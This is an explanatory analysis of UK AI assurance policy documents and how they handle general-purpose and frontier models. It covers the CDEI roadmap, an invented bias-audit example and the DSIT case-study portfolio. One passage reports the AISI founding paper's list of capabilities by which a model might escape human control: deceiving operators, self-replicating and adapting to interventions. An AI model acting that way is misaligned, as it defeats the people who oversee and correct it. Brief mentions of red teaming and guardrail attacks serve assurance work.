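# How UK AI assurance policy documents treat general-purpose and frontier models

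## What is AI assurance, and which documents set UK policy on it?

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how far an AI system can be trusted. Accountants and product-safety inspectors do similar work. Since 2021 the UK government has tried to grow a market of firms that provide AI assurance, and it has published five main documents to support this. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit, began the series, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) now runs the programme.

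CDEI published its roadmap in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released. By September 2025, DSIT was writing that AI able to match or beat people at most cognitive tasks looked increasingly likely to arrive soon. In between, the government set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI, or the Institute), as a separate body to study and test the most capable models. Britain therefore has two official efforts to find out whether AI deserves trust, an assurance market and a state research body, and policymakers have to decide which of them deals with the most powerful models.

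### How assurance works

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, and the audit of a company's accounts is still the easiest example. The directors draw up the accounts and have an interest in making the figures look good. Investors want to rely on the accounts but cannot go through the books themselves. So an outside accountancy firm examines invoices and bank records (measuring), compares them against accounting standards (evaluating) and publishes a signed opinion (communicating).

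The extended version of CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) uses accountants' list of what assurance requires. Assurance involves three parties: one responsible for the thing being examined, a practitioner who examines it, and a user who relies on the result. It also requires an agreed subject, suitable criteria, enough good evidence and a conclusion.

DSIT's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) applies the assurance process to AI. Measuring means gathering quantitative or qualitative data on how a system functions. Evaluating means assessing its risks and effects, for instance against benchmarks in a technical standard. Communicating can mean producing a report, a dashboard or, in the longer term, a certificate. In one of the paper's examples, a company has built a system to sift job applicants. An outside auditor obtains data and access, tests the results,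 and finds that the model is more likely to pass applicants who live in a certain area. Home address can correlate with ethnicity or age, so the auditor reports a possible bias and recommends changes.

Assuring AI differs most from auditing accounts in the criteria used. Accounting standards are old and detailed, while many AI standards are new or unfinished. DSIT's guidance says this matters because "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

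CDEI arranged assurance techniques on a spectrum from impact assessment, which relies on expert judgement about harms that nobody can yet observe, to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Formal verification cannot help where the requirement is vague or disputed, such as fairness in a system's outputs. Most questions about very large harms from AI lie towards the uncertain end of the spectrum, near impact assessment, where assurers have the least to measure.

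The aim of all this is what CDEI called justified trust. People may trust a system that does not deserve it, or refuse one that does, and good evidence should correct both mistakes. Whether anyone believes the evidence depends partly on who produced it:

- **First-party assurance** is a developer's check of its own system.
- **Second-party assurance** is a check by a customer or user, such as a bank that tests a model before buying it.
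- **Third-party assurance** is a check by a body independent of both the developer and the user.

The UK government's *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy in the UK*, which covers products of every kind, treats a body as a third party if it has no interest in the outcome. It states no general preference for third-party checks, but UK policy on AI shows a much clearer preference for them. CDEI argued in 2021 that AI suppliers' business interests would often make first- and second-party assurance insufficient, and DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is a plan for independent assurance firms.

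A third-party assurer's independence is limited, though, because the company whose system it examines often pays its fee, as with a financial auditor. CDEI warned of one part of this problem, "ethics washing", in which companies commission only the checks that will help their reputation.

### Models, systems and severe risks

An AI model is software that has picked up patterns from its training data through machine learning. An AI system is a product or tool that uses one or more models. DSIT gives GPT-4 as an example of a model and ChatGPT, which used GPT-4, as an example of a system. An assurer can examine the model, the system, the training data, or how an organisation uses the system in practice.

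The distinction matters because a single model can be used in thousands of products. If a recruitment firm builds a tool for sifting applications on GPT-4, an audit of the tool can show whether it treats applicants fairly, but almost nothing about whether GPT-4 could help someone plan a cyberattack. The firm lacks the access to find that out and has little reason to try. Laboratory tests of GPT-4 also cannot establish whether the firm uses it sensibly.

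Official usage is less consistent than this. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Institute's founding paper, defines an AI system as the complete hardware and software setup through which a developer builds models or makes them available. It then uses "AI system evaluations" for work that includes what most specialists would call model testing. Anyone comparing the documents has to check what the testers examine, whichever term a document uses.

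Four more terms recur throughout.

A **general-purpose model**, also called a foundation model, can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products. Large language models such as GPT-4 are the best-known kind.

A **frontier model** is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model in 2023 and no longer is, though it is still a general-purpose model. In the founding paper, DSIT acknowledged that "frontier AI" and "advanced AI" are contested terms and used both for the cutting edge of the field. It also included narrow AI (AI that does one specific task) in the Institute's scope where the potential for harm is high.

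A **dangerous capability** is an ability of a model that could cause severe harm. The standard examples are giving substantial help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. DSIT's founding paper adds abilities that might let a model escape human control, such as deceiving its operators, replicating itself without help and adapting to people's attempts to intervene.

**Catastrophic risk** is the risk of harm on a very large scale, up to and including human extinction (also called existential risk). The same DSIT paper reported that some experts feared a permanent loss of human control over advanced systems.

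Testers can try to measure what a model is able to do, but their findings are only part of an estimate of risk. The likelihood of a catastrophe also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards are in place and what people want to do with it.

### Two institutions in one department

The government founded CDEI in 2018. CDEI was part of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport when it began work on its roadmap, according to UKAuthority's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation works on AI assurance roadmap*. It later came under DSIT, which the government created in February 2023.

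On 6 February 2024 CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA). According to DSIT's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024), the new name reflected the unit's mission more accurately. On 22 January 2025 the RTA's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that other parts of DSIT would absorb the unit. Its work on the assurance market went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and its work on the public sector's own use of AI went to the Government Digital Service. The minister Ian Murray confirmed this in a written answer on 20 October 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025).

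RTA therefore no longer existed when the 2025 roadmap appeared. The programme continued, and the 2024 and 2025 documents give the same email address for enquiries.

In April 2023 the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million in initial funding. In November 2023 the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body that would evaluate advanced AI and do research but would not be a regulator.

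Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. DSIT's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the Institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the Institute's work would not change. His letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later (Kyle, 2025) gives the same date and reason for the renaming.

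Both efforts sit inside DSIT. A handover, meaning a passage in an assurance document that assigns frontier risks to the Institute, therefore passes those risks to a different part of the same department, under the same Secretary of State, rather than to a regulator or another ministry. The two efforts also overlap. In 2026, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* named the Institute and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, as leading the innovation and measurement side of the government's new assurance consortium.

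### The five documents

The series opens with the short version of CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), which came with the extended version and a practical guide. Eighteen months later, CDEI used *From principles to practice* (2023) to launch a collection of case studies with the trade association techUK. That collection is now DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*. The introductory guidance followed in February 2024. That November, DSIT published a market survey, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), in which it promised the roadmap that it published in 2025.

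| Document | Date | Author | Official status | Intended reader | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem | 8 December 2021 | CDEI | Independent report | Decision makers (short version); readers who want the research (extended version) | Set out the steps and roles needed to build an assurance industry within five years |
| Portfolio of AI assurance techniques | 7 June 2023, with later additions | CDEI, with techUK | Guidance | Anyone who designs, develops, deploys or buys AI-enabled systems | Show real examples of assurance techniques |
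| Introduction to AI assurance | 12 February 2024 | DSIT (RTA) | Guidance | Practitioners, industry and regulators new to the subject | Explain the main terms, techniques and standards |
| Assuring a Responsible Future for AI | 6 November 2024 | DSIT (RTA) | Research and analysis | None named; the closing appeal is to organisations working on assurance | Survey the UK market and list government actions to expand it |
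| Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap | 3 September 2025 | DSIT | Policy paper | None named; the closing appeal is again to those working on assurance | Set out first steps to support independent assurance firms |

Although the roadmap is labelled an "independent report", it is fair to read it as government policy thinking that stops short of a formal commitment. In its press release, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes world first roadmap*, CDEI described itself as belonging to the UK government. A minister wrote the roadmap's foreword, and its publication fulfilled a promise in the government's National AI Strategy. The portfolio's label, "guidance", can suggest more government backing than its case studies have. DSIT states that including a case study does not endorse the technique or the firm behind it.

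None of the five documents creates a legal duty. DSIT's guidance mentions data protection law, which companies must already obey under statute. The market survey refers to a government plan for binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most powerful systems, but does not itself impose them. The code of ethics for assurers in the 2025 roadmap would be voluntary.

So the documents can show which problems officials noticed, which they proposed to spend money on, and which they expected someone else to handle.

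### Searching the texts for frontier AI

The texts differ in length and purpose, so a fair comparison starts by searching each for the same ten terms: *general-purpose*, *foundation model*, *large language model*, *frontier*, *advanced*, *transformative*, *dangerous*, *catastrophic*, *existential* and *AISI*. The search for *AISI* has to include both of the Institute's full names, because DSIT's 2025 roadmap spells out the name instead of using the acronym.

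Each hit then goes into one of four groups: passing examples, named risks, proposed actions and handovers. A passing example mentions a model only to illustrate what AI is, for instance by citing ChatGPT to explain recent progress. A named risk is a possible harm for which the document proposes nothing specific. A proposed action commits the government to something, such as research or funding. Some passages fit two groups. In the market survey, for example, DSIT promised joint work between RTA and the Institute, which is an action and partly a handover.

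Many of the search hits are false. In 2021, CDEI called AI a "general purpose group of technologies", which refers to AI as a whole rather than to general-purpose models. The extended roadmap also describes a piece of verification software as a "general-purpose automated reasoning engine". "Transformative" is an even less reliable search term, because only the surrounding sentences show which meaning applies. The 2021 roadmap uses it to describe economic opportunities, whereas the 2025 roadmap uses "transformative AI" to mean AI at or above human level across most cognitive tasks.

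A search can also miss relevant passages, an error that is harder to catch because these passages may contain none of the ten terms. In 2025, for example, DSIT wrote of "high-capability" and "highly capable" systems, and neither phrase is on the list. Several of the documents present some content in diagrams, which a text search may miss. The portfolio's case studies are on separate web pages, so a search of its main page covers only the introduction.

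The number of search hits also does not measure importance, since one sentence that commits money can matter more than a dozen that mention advanced AI in a foreword. The passages around each hit still need to be read in full.

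## What kinds of AI did the 2021 roadmap have in mind?

CDEI wrote the 2021 roadmap with specific products in mind, such as tools that sift job applications, software in medical devices and driverless vehicles. Each has a known job, and people can say roughly what doing it badly would mean. Neither version of the roadmap has a passage about general-purpose models, dangerous capabilities or catastrophic risk. Still, much of what CDEI wrote about the limits of assurance also applies to general-purpose models.

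### A new industry in five years

In the short version of the roadmap, CDEI aimed for a "thriving and effective" assurance industry in Britain within five years, or by December 2026. Its model was the cyber security industry, which employed 43,000 full-time workers in the UK in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. CDEI thought AI assurance could also be worth billions if it grew the same way.

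This commercial aim affects which risks get attention, because an assurance firm can only sell checks that customers want to buy. In 2021, CDEI found that early customers were worried mainly about their reputations and that public awareness was growing fastest around bias. It wanted demand to spread across the full range of AI risks, but the range it described included nothing like a dangerous capability.

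The table lists CDEI's six priority areas and the AI that the extended version uses as an example for each.

| Priority area | What CDEI wanted | AI used as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Companies that build, buy or use AI understand its risks and ask for evidence | No particular system; well-known failures, especially over bias |
| Market | Large and small firms offer a variety of assurance services | Driverless vehicles, autonomous ships, a medical symptom checker |
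| Standards | Standards bodies agree on ways to measure risk and manage AI | Tools for measuring bias, AI in medical settings |
| Profession | Professional bodies accredit assurers | None; comparisons with accountants and solicitors |
| Regulation | Regulators turn their concerns into requirements that an assurer can check | Medical devices, a chatbot that recommends content |
| Independent research | Companies give outside researchers more access | Facial recognition |

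The chatbot is the closest example to a language model in either version, and CDEI used it as a low-risk example. CDEI wrote that a medical device would need far stricter assurance than a chatbot that recommends content in a media app. That was sensible at the time, when most chatbots could do little else. But a chatbot that runs on GPT-4 can also answer questions about chemistry, so its role in the media app no longer determines how much harm it could do.

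### What the word search finds

The extended version has two hits for *general purpose*, both of them the false hits already mentioned. CDEI described AI as a general-purpose group of technologies and argued that, because people can apply it in so many fields, an assurer needs to know the field as well as the technology. This is good advice for a hospital system, but it assumes that somebody has chosen the field before the assurer starts work.

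The 2021 roadmap uses *frontier* only in the name of a consultancy, Frontier Economics. It does not contain *foundation model*, *large language model*, *dangerous*, *catastrophic* or *existential*, nor does it mention *AISI*, which was founded two years later. The other search terms turn up nothing relevant.

Reading the roadmap in full turns up a few passages that come closer to describing general-purpose models than any of the search hits do. CDEI noted that AI's scalability makes it hard to settle on legitimate values for a system that operates across many societies and jurisdictions. It also noted that a developer's product may pass through several layers of business customers before it reaches a consumer. Both observations apply well to general-purpose models, but CDEI made them about AI in general and did not develop them.

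The only large-scale disaster in the roadmap is the financial crisis of 2008. CDEI used it, along with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, to show that even mature assurance industries fail. Credit rating agencies had given mortgage securities their top rating while ignoring correlated risk, the chance that many loans would default together. CDEI drew only a lesson about vigilance. It could have added that a single model inside thousands of products also creates correlated risk, because a flaw in the model can appear in all of them at once.

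CDEI's *Enabling trustworthy innovation by assuring AI systems* (2021), a blog post from launch day, is the most concrete source on the risks CDEI had in mind. Its examples are recruitment tools that favoured men, healthcare systems that recommended unsafe treatments, and vehicles whose cameras struggled with poor light and partly hidden road signs. The short version adds privacy, security and compliance with regulations. Some of these failures can kill people, but they do so one patient or one crash at a time, and the victims are usually bystanders or people the system was supposed to serve.

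### Techniques for certain and uncertain questions

The extended version lists nine assurance techniques, which CDEI placed on the spectrum from impact assessment to formal verification. Organisations carry out an impact assessment before they introduce a system and an impact evaluation afterwards. The Canadian government, for instance, makes its departments complete a questionnaire on automated decision systems, with 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation. A risk assessment identifies what could disrupt the company itself, such as damage to its reputation. Bias audits check a system's inputs and outputs for unfairness, and compliance audits check a company's conduct against rules.

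Towards the certain end, an independent body can certify a product against an objective standard, or an assessor can check that it meets requirements before it goes on sale. Performance testing compares a system with numerical benchmarks, and formal verification is at the far end. The CDEI diagram in the short version leaves out risk assessment and places the other eight techniques between the labels "More ambiguous, unknown" and "More explicit, certain".

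The practical guide that came with the roadmap explains why some properties are harder to assure than others. The TEA platform's *Understanding the Assurance Ecosystem*, a training resource adapted from the guide, reproduces its four scales, which run from observable to unobservable, objective to subjective, explicit to ambiguous, and certain to uncertain. The platform gives a kettle as an example of a simple product with properties that are straightforward to measure. Whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon is much harder to assess. Testers can observe the model's answers but not the attack those answers might make possible, and experts may disagree about how much help is too much.

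The December roadmap's list of techniques leaves out red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, without explanation. CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) had included it eight months earlier. Perhaps CDEI thought of it as a form of performance testing. The omission matters in hindsight because red teaming is one of the main ways to look for dangerous capabilities, for which there may be no benchmark yet.

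The same post divides assurance into two families. Compliance assurance compares a system with existing standards, and CDEI considered independent third parties essential for it. Risk assurance, which includes red teaming, asks open-ended questions about how a system works and what harm it could do. CDEI wrote that independence was "not strictly required" for this second family, so a company could search for unknown harms itself. That is reasonable for a company with a CV-sifting tool, but much less so for one that has spent a great deal of money on a frontier model and would prefer not to find a reason to withhold it.

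### The five elements in a bias audit

CDEI thought AI assurance should have the same five elements as assurance in accounting: three parties, a subject, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. It gave no worked example, so the one below is invented.

A retailer buys a tool that screens applications for store manager jobs, and hires an auditor to check whether it treats men and women equally. "Equally" is too vague to measure, so they agree on a narrower subject, the tool's decisions on 1,000 recent applications. Their criterion is that the share of women who pass must be at least 80% of the share of men who pass. American regulators have long used this threshold as a rule of thumb in employment cases, but CDEI did not propose a threshold.

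| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Passed by the tool | 180 (30%) | 80 (20%) |
| Applicants who meet the written job requirements | 240 | 100 |
| Of these, passed by the tool | 168 (70%) | 70 (70%) |

Women pass at a rate of 20% and men at 30%. The ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or about 67%, so the tool fails.

The vendor objects and points to the last row, where the tool passes 70% of both the men and the women who meet the job requirements. It also wrongly passes about 3% of unqualified applicants of each sex (12 of 360 men and 10 of 300 women).

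Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things that people call fairness. More data won't show which one the auditor should have used, so the parties need to agree on the criterion before anyone runs the test. CDEI complained that researchers had produced so many measures of bias that companies and assurers struggled to know what any result meant. It asked standards bodies to settle on fewer measures, and expected the acceptable amount of bias to keep varying with context.

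The auditor can also test the tool with pairs of equally good CVs that carry different names. CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), another of the blog posts that preceded the roadmap, uses such pairs to explain bias audits. Suppose the auditor submits 500 pairs, each with one man's name and one woman's, and the tool gives both CVs the same result in 496 of them. The name then accounts for very little of the gap between men's and women's results, and the auditor should look for other causes, perhaps in the job requirements.

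| Element | In the CV audit | Needs a known use? | Needs an agreed standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-party relationship | The vendor is responsible, the auditor examines and the retailer relies on the result | Partly, to identify who relies on the result | No |
| Subject matter | The tool's decisions on 1,000 applications | Yes | No |
| Criteria | Women's pass rate at least 80% of men's | Yes | Yes |
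| Evidence | Records of decisions and 500 pairs of CVs | Yes | Partly, to settle how much is enough |
| Conclusion | The tool missed the agreed threshold for this job | Yes | Yes |

If the vendor built its tool on a general-purpose model, somebody may want assurance of the model itself. The developer is still responsible and an auditor can still examine the model, but the parties who rely on the result are now every company that builds on it and everyone whom its misuse could harm. CDEI said that where an assessment is subjective, the party who relies on it has to accept the criteria. The general public can't do that in a meeting, as a retailer can. The auditor also has no set of a thousand applications to count and must decide which of the model's many possible uses to examine.

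*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short introductory guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), also describes this problem. It explains that without requirements, nobody can demonstrate confidence in a system's behaviour, because nobody knows what the system was for. As a partial solution, Dstl suggested that where it is too hard to describe everything a system may do, an assurer can concentrate on what it must never do.

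This advice also works well for general-purpose models. An assurer who cannot list every use of a model can still pick a few outcomes that would be unacceptable in any use, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, and look for those. Unknown uses therefore make assurance harder, but not impossible. However, somebody has to choose the unacceptable outcomes and decide how much evidence of their absence is enough. CDEI expected regulators to do this within their own sectors, with data protection, competition and equality bodies working across them. None of these bodies is an obvious choice to assess whether a model can help with a weapon.

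Researchers who design assurance methods still tend to find it easier to start from a known use. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for example, presents a framework that its developers tested on a document-tagging tool in a large company and a housing-allocation tool in a government agency. The 2021 roadmap could easily have covered either tool.

### The limits that CDEI admitted

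CDEI was fairly candid about what assurance cannot do, and its warnings have aged better than its examples.

CDEI warned that if an assessor promised a system would have no harmful effects on society, the promise could itself increase the harm, because people would take less care over effects that nobody had foreseen. It also warned that certificates that aren't based on an agreed standard can give false confidence to the people who rely on them.

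This applies more strongly to general-purpose models than to almost anything CDEI discussed. If testers spend two weeks trying and failing to get instructions for a cyberattack out of a model, they learn only that their methods did not work in that time. A better prompt might succeed the next day, and so might the same prompt after a customer connects the model to new software. An honest conclusion therefore has to describe what the testers tried as well as the result, and a certificate marked only "safe" omits the first part.

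CDEI also warned that performance tests can show whether a system meets its requirements, but not whether those requirements are the right ones. It said that most software accidents trace back to flawed requirements rather than to errors in coding or testing. In the invented audit, the retailer might have demanded five years of unbroken employment. The tool could apply that rule perfectly and pass every test, but the rule would exclude many people who had taken time off to raise children, which could explain why fewer of the women qualified.

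With a general-purpose model, the problem starts earlier, when requirements are written, because no developer can write them for every use. A good test score therefore gives little evidence about behaviour that nobody thought to specify. CDEI added that safe components can interact in unsafe ways and that complex systems drift towards unsafe conditions unless someone monitors them. Developers who build on a general-purpose model keep connecting it to new components, often long after the original tests.

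Companies may refuse to give outside auditors access to their models and data for fear of losing trade secrets, and CDEI called this a significant challenge for independent assurance. It wanted assurers to have enough access while companies kept their intellectual property, but did not explain how to arrange that. This problem already affected general-purpose models in 2021. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an online service without releasing the model itself, so outsiders could study its answers but not its inner workings. DSIT was still looking for remedies in its 2025 roadmap.

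Not every limit carries over. For example, CDEI pointed out that a company may need to collect more data on sex or ethnicity to test for bias, which conflicts with the aim of collecting as little personal data as possible. This conflict matters a great deal in recruitment but hardly at all when testing whether a model will help with cyberattacks.

In the main academic response, the peer-reviewed *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap* (2022), Barrance, Kazim and colleagues doubted that accountancy and cyber security were good models for AI assurance. They argued that both are mature industries with settled rules, and that neither is as broad as AI. They also warned that standards take a long time to write and that newer technology may overtake them. Later events support this warning. CDEI had urged standards bodies to begin with a standard for managing AI within organisations.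 The one then in preparation, ISO 42001, came out in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT.

Barrance and colleagues were more pessimistic than CDEI about access. They thought it implausible that companies would open up systems that earn them money, and noted that private firms had no duty to be transparent about their algorithms. Companies that did explain their algorithms often did so under pressure. HireVue, an American firm that sells software for assessing job candidates, published an explanation of its system after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Barrance and colleagues concluded that either the law or the industry's culture would have to change.

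They also observed that an assurer in an industry without proper certification effectively takes on the risk if a system later fails, and they wanted assurers and developers to share that risk. This seems workable for a CV-sifting tool. But no assurance firm could cover its share of the losses from a catastrophe, so its financial stake in being right would be small compared with the harm.

The authors all worked at Holistic AI, which sells AI assurance and which CDEI had used as an example in the roadmap. Rules forcing companies to open up would probably help Holistic AI's business. The authors' criticism is still useful because it mostly gives reasons why their own trade is difficult. But they did not raise the absence of general-purpose models from the roadmap. Their examples of failure were Amazon's recruitment tool, which was biased against women, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted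 offensive tweets in 2016.

### Were these models unknown in 2021?

General-purpose models were already publicly known when CDEI published the roadmap, so their novelty is unlikely to explain the gap. OpenAI had published GPT-3 in May 2020, more than eighteen months earlier. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report published by Stanford University researchers in August 2021, introduced the term "foundation models" and included sections on misuse and AI safety. The government's National AI Strategy mentioned the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence in September 2021.

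CDEI was also following AI research. The short version of the roadmap cites DeepMind's November 2020 announcement about AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as evidence of what AI could achieve. GPT-3 had come out six months earlier.

A more plausible explanation is that few British companies used general-purpose models, even though people in the field knew about them. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021, weeks before the roadmap came out. If an official had asked businesses which AI systems worried them, they would have named recruitment software long before language models.

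CDEI began its assurance programme in 2020 and linked it to its own review of bias in algorithmic decisions. It drew on pilot projects with companies and on its work with public bodies in recruitment, policing and defence. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021, as Barrance and colleagues describe it, similarly sorted AI largely by use, with strict rules for areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. No official has explained why the roadmap omits general-purpose models, but the omission seems more likely to reflect the programme's origins in work on biased decisions, at a time when policymakers classified AI by use, than ignorance of such models.

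Few customers had bought general-purpose models in 2021, so the roadmap could fairly leave them out of its description of the assurance market. It had more reason to include them in its plan for the next five years, and OpenAI released ChatGPT within the first of those years.

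## Does the portfolio of assurance techniques cover large general-purpose models?

The portfolio of AI assurance techniques opened on 7 June 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At least four of its entries describe tests of a large language model or a product built on one. The tests in these four entries check for bias, inaccuracy and breaches of a company's own rules, in uses the customer has already chosen, but not for dangerous capabilities.

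### How the collection came together

The portfolio is a searchable set of case studies on GOV.UK in which companies, universities and public bodies describe their own techniques. techUK gathered the first case studies in 2022 through an online form, *AI Assurance case studies*. Submitters had up to 200 words to describe their technique and could add up to 200 each on its benefits and limitations. CDEI then screened the answers for relevance to assurance and to the government's proposed principles for regulating AI. Most entries explain how the technique serves the five principles in the 2023 white paper on AI regulation: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress.

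DSIT says it does not endorse the entries, but others have described them more favourably. The OECD copies them into its own catalogue of AI tools, and its announcement, *UK and OECD.AI come together to give AI actors a valuable resource*, called them "vetted" and "high-quality". Enzai, which sells AI governance software, advertised that CDEI had "featured" four of its products. Readers could mistake either description for official approval. But on the form, techUK mentioned only a check on relevance, and officials did not promise to repeat anyone's tests.

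The law firm Burges Salmon counted 14 case studies at the portfolio's launch. By September there were 28, according to Biometric Update's *UK advisory firm launches AI and biometrics risk assessment tool*. Whittaker's *AI assurance techniques* later put the total at 72, and a GOV.UK index page, *Document type*, listed 75 by mid-2026. Whittaker's post is undated, but he probably wrote it before DSIT broke up RTA in early 2025, because he describes RTA as the unit in charge. If so, the portfolio has hardly grown since.

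Some contributors have several entries. Advai, a British company that tests how AI systems stand up to attack, has at least six. Enzai and Holistic AI have at least four each, and FairNow, which sells bias tests and governance software, has at least three. Together, these four companies account for nearly a quarter of the collection.

### What a user can search for

The portfolio's main page contains none of the ten search terms, which include *general-purpose* and *AISI*. The search page has six filters with 56 options in total, none of which is for general-purpose models or severe misuse.

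| Filter | Number of options | Closest options |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | 9 | Natural language processing and generation; virtual agents or artificial conversational interfaces |
| Sector | 18 | Public administration and defence |
| Regulatory principle | 5 | Safety, security and robustness |
| Business function | 10 | Risk management |
| Assurance technique | 11 | Risk assessment; performance testing |
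| Approach (technical, procedural or educational) | 3 | Technical |

Readers looking for work on language models can start with the two language options under "use case", but these also cover older and much narrower software, such as email sorters and chatbots with scripted answers. "Safety, security and robustness" is broader still, since companies can also use it for problems such as a driverless car's poor performance in fog.

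The technique filter has options for data assurance and assurance warranties, which were not among the nine techniques in the 2021 roadmap. It has no option for red teaming, although some contributors do it. For example, *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks* describes a red-teaming exercise in which Advai tried to fool a system that checks people's identity from their faces.

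The sector and business function filters show most clearly how officials expected people to use the portfolio. A hospital manager or a human resources department can find examples from similar organisations. A general-purpose model has no single sector or function, so its developer would have to select nearly all of the filter options or none.

### Thirteen entries

Of the portfolio's 75 entries, 13 were read in full, and four of those concern language models. Keyword searches for language-model terms turned up some of the 13, so the sample probably overstates how common the subject is. At least four entries in the portfolio concern language models, but the sample cannot support an estimate of the total.

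Three of the other nine clearly deal with different kinds of AI. One is Advai's facial verification test, and another is Holistic AI's *Open Source Library*, a set of bias measures for software that sorts, scores or recommends things. In the third, Citadel AI's entry with the British Standards Institution, the company says its testing tools did not yet support language models or other generative AI in May 2023, a month before the portfolio opened. This suggests that some of the first contributors were still adapting their tools to systems like ChatGPT.

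The remaining six describe methods or management tools that could be applied to a product containing a language model, though the submitters do not discuss this use. Two are governance platforms, Holistic AI's *Governance, Risk and Compliance Platform* (2023) and the *Lumenova AI Governance, Risk Management, and Compliance Platform*. Both companies concede that their risk ratings depend on accurate information from users, who may not have built the system and may not understand it well. Sheffield Hallam University's *Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence* is a self-assessment for police forces. The other three are an audit service, a stress-testing method and a framework for national security agencies.

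### Tests of applications

Two of the four language-model entries test an application built on a model.

FairNow's *Conversational AI and Chatbot Bias Assessment* applies the idea of paired CVs to chatbots. FairNow writes messages like those a company's customers might send, adding details that associate the sender with a particular race or gender. It then compares the chatbot's answers to see whether it treats one group better than another. If the company can share logs of past conversations, FairNow uses them to make the messages more realistic.

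FairNow admits that small changes in a message's wording can shift the results unexpectedly, and that researchers do not yet fully understand why. The assessment covers race and gender but not age. FairNow also says it did not design the assessment to measure a chatbot's safety or security.

The second entry, *Resaro's Bias Audit*, concerns a tool that drafts school testimonials in Singapore. Teachers enter a student's achievements, activities and personal qualities, and a language model writes a testimonial the student can send to a university. *Evaluating Fairness of LLM-Generated Testimonials*, the government developers' account of the project, calls the tool Appraiser and explains that they wanted to check it for bias before wider release.

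Resaro generated testimonials for a range of invented students. It scored each testimonial for emotional tone and formality, and sorted the adjectives into seven categories linked to gender stereotypes, such as assertiveness, leadership and concern for others. It then used regression to check whether gender or race changed the scores of testimonials for students with otherwise similar records. Resaro does not give the bias results in its entry, but it reports that a small proportion of testimonials contained invented facts and that the model sometimes misunderstood the local context. The agency dealt with both problems before release.

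This is the most rigorous of the four, and Resaro acknowledges its limits. Resaro's access to the underlying model or system restricts what an audit can cover, and real teachers may enter different information from the sample profiles. The audit also needs repeating if the developer changes the underlying model. An assurer who examines a product therefore depends on the model's developer, which may have no contract with the assurer and no duty to tell it about changes.

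### Tests closer to the model

The other two entries come closer to testing the model itself. CarefulAI's *Prompt-LLM Improvement Method* starts from the complaint that published benchmark scores are little help in judging whether a model suits a particular job. CarefulAI collects questions and acceptable answers for one use, and at least three specialists or users check each of them. For a mental health service, the set would include phrases that suggest a user is suicidal, along with the right responses. CarefulAI then generates similar questions to widen the test and runs the set on one or more models.

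CarefulAI says this makes it ten times quicker to get acceptable answers, and that a user needs between 150 and 750 interactions with a model rather than tens of thousands. The entry gives no data for either figure. CarefulAI accepts that the method depends on good safety rules and on specialists with time to help, and that nobody yet understands well how a model's performance varies with the type of prompt.

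Customers can run the same questions on several models, so the method lets them compare models, but only for one job. A model that answers suicidal patients well could also be good at writing malicious software, and a mental health question set would not reveal that.

Advai's *Robustness Assurance Framework for Guardrail Implementation in Large Language Models* (2023) comes closest of the thirteen to testing the underlying model. Advai attacks a language model with inputs meant to make it misbehave, then uses the results to strengthen the guardrails, the controls that keep the model's answers within set limits. Advai developed the attacks on several models with different designs, so it expects them to work on many others.

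However, the customer sets the limits. Advai says it aims to let a model speak safely on a business's behalf, and it measures success against that business's needs and ethics. It warns that the measures may not fully work and "simply skew the risk calculation in favour of deploying the LLM". That may be good enough for a shop's customer service chatbot, but it would be an alarming standard for a model that might help with a biological weapon, where the first question is whether to deploy it at all.

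A later test by Advai illustrates why results for an application do not carry over to the model. The AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025), a case study published in Singapore, reports that the design of a generative AI application can affect how well it resists attack. For example, limiting each user to a single exchange or restricting what users may enter can help. Two products running on the same model can therefore get very different results. The testers also found that ready-made benchmarks were a poor guide to overall robustness, which supports CarefulAI's complaint.

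### The national security entry

Judging by title alone, the portfolio entry closest to severe risk is *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The entry summarises a January 2024 report by the institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) on how a security agency can judge an AI system built by a private supplier.

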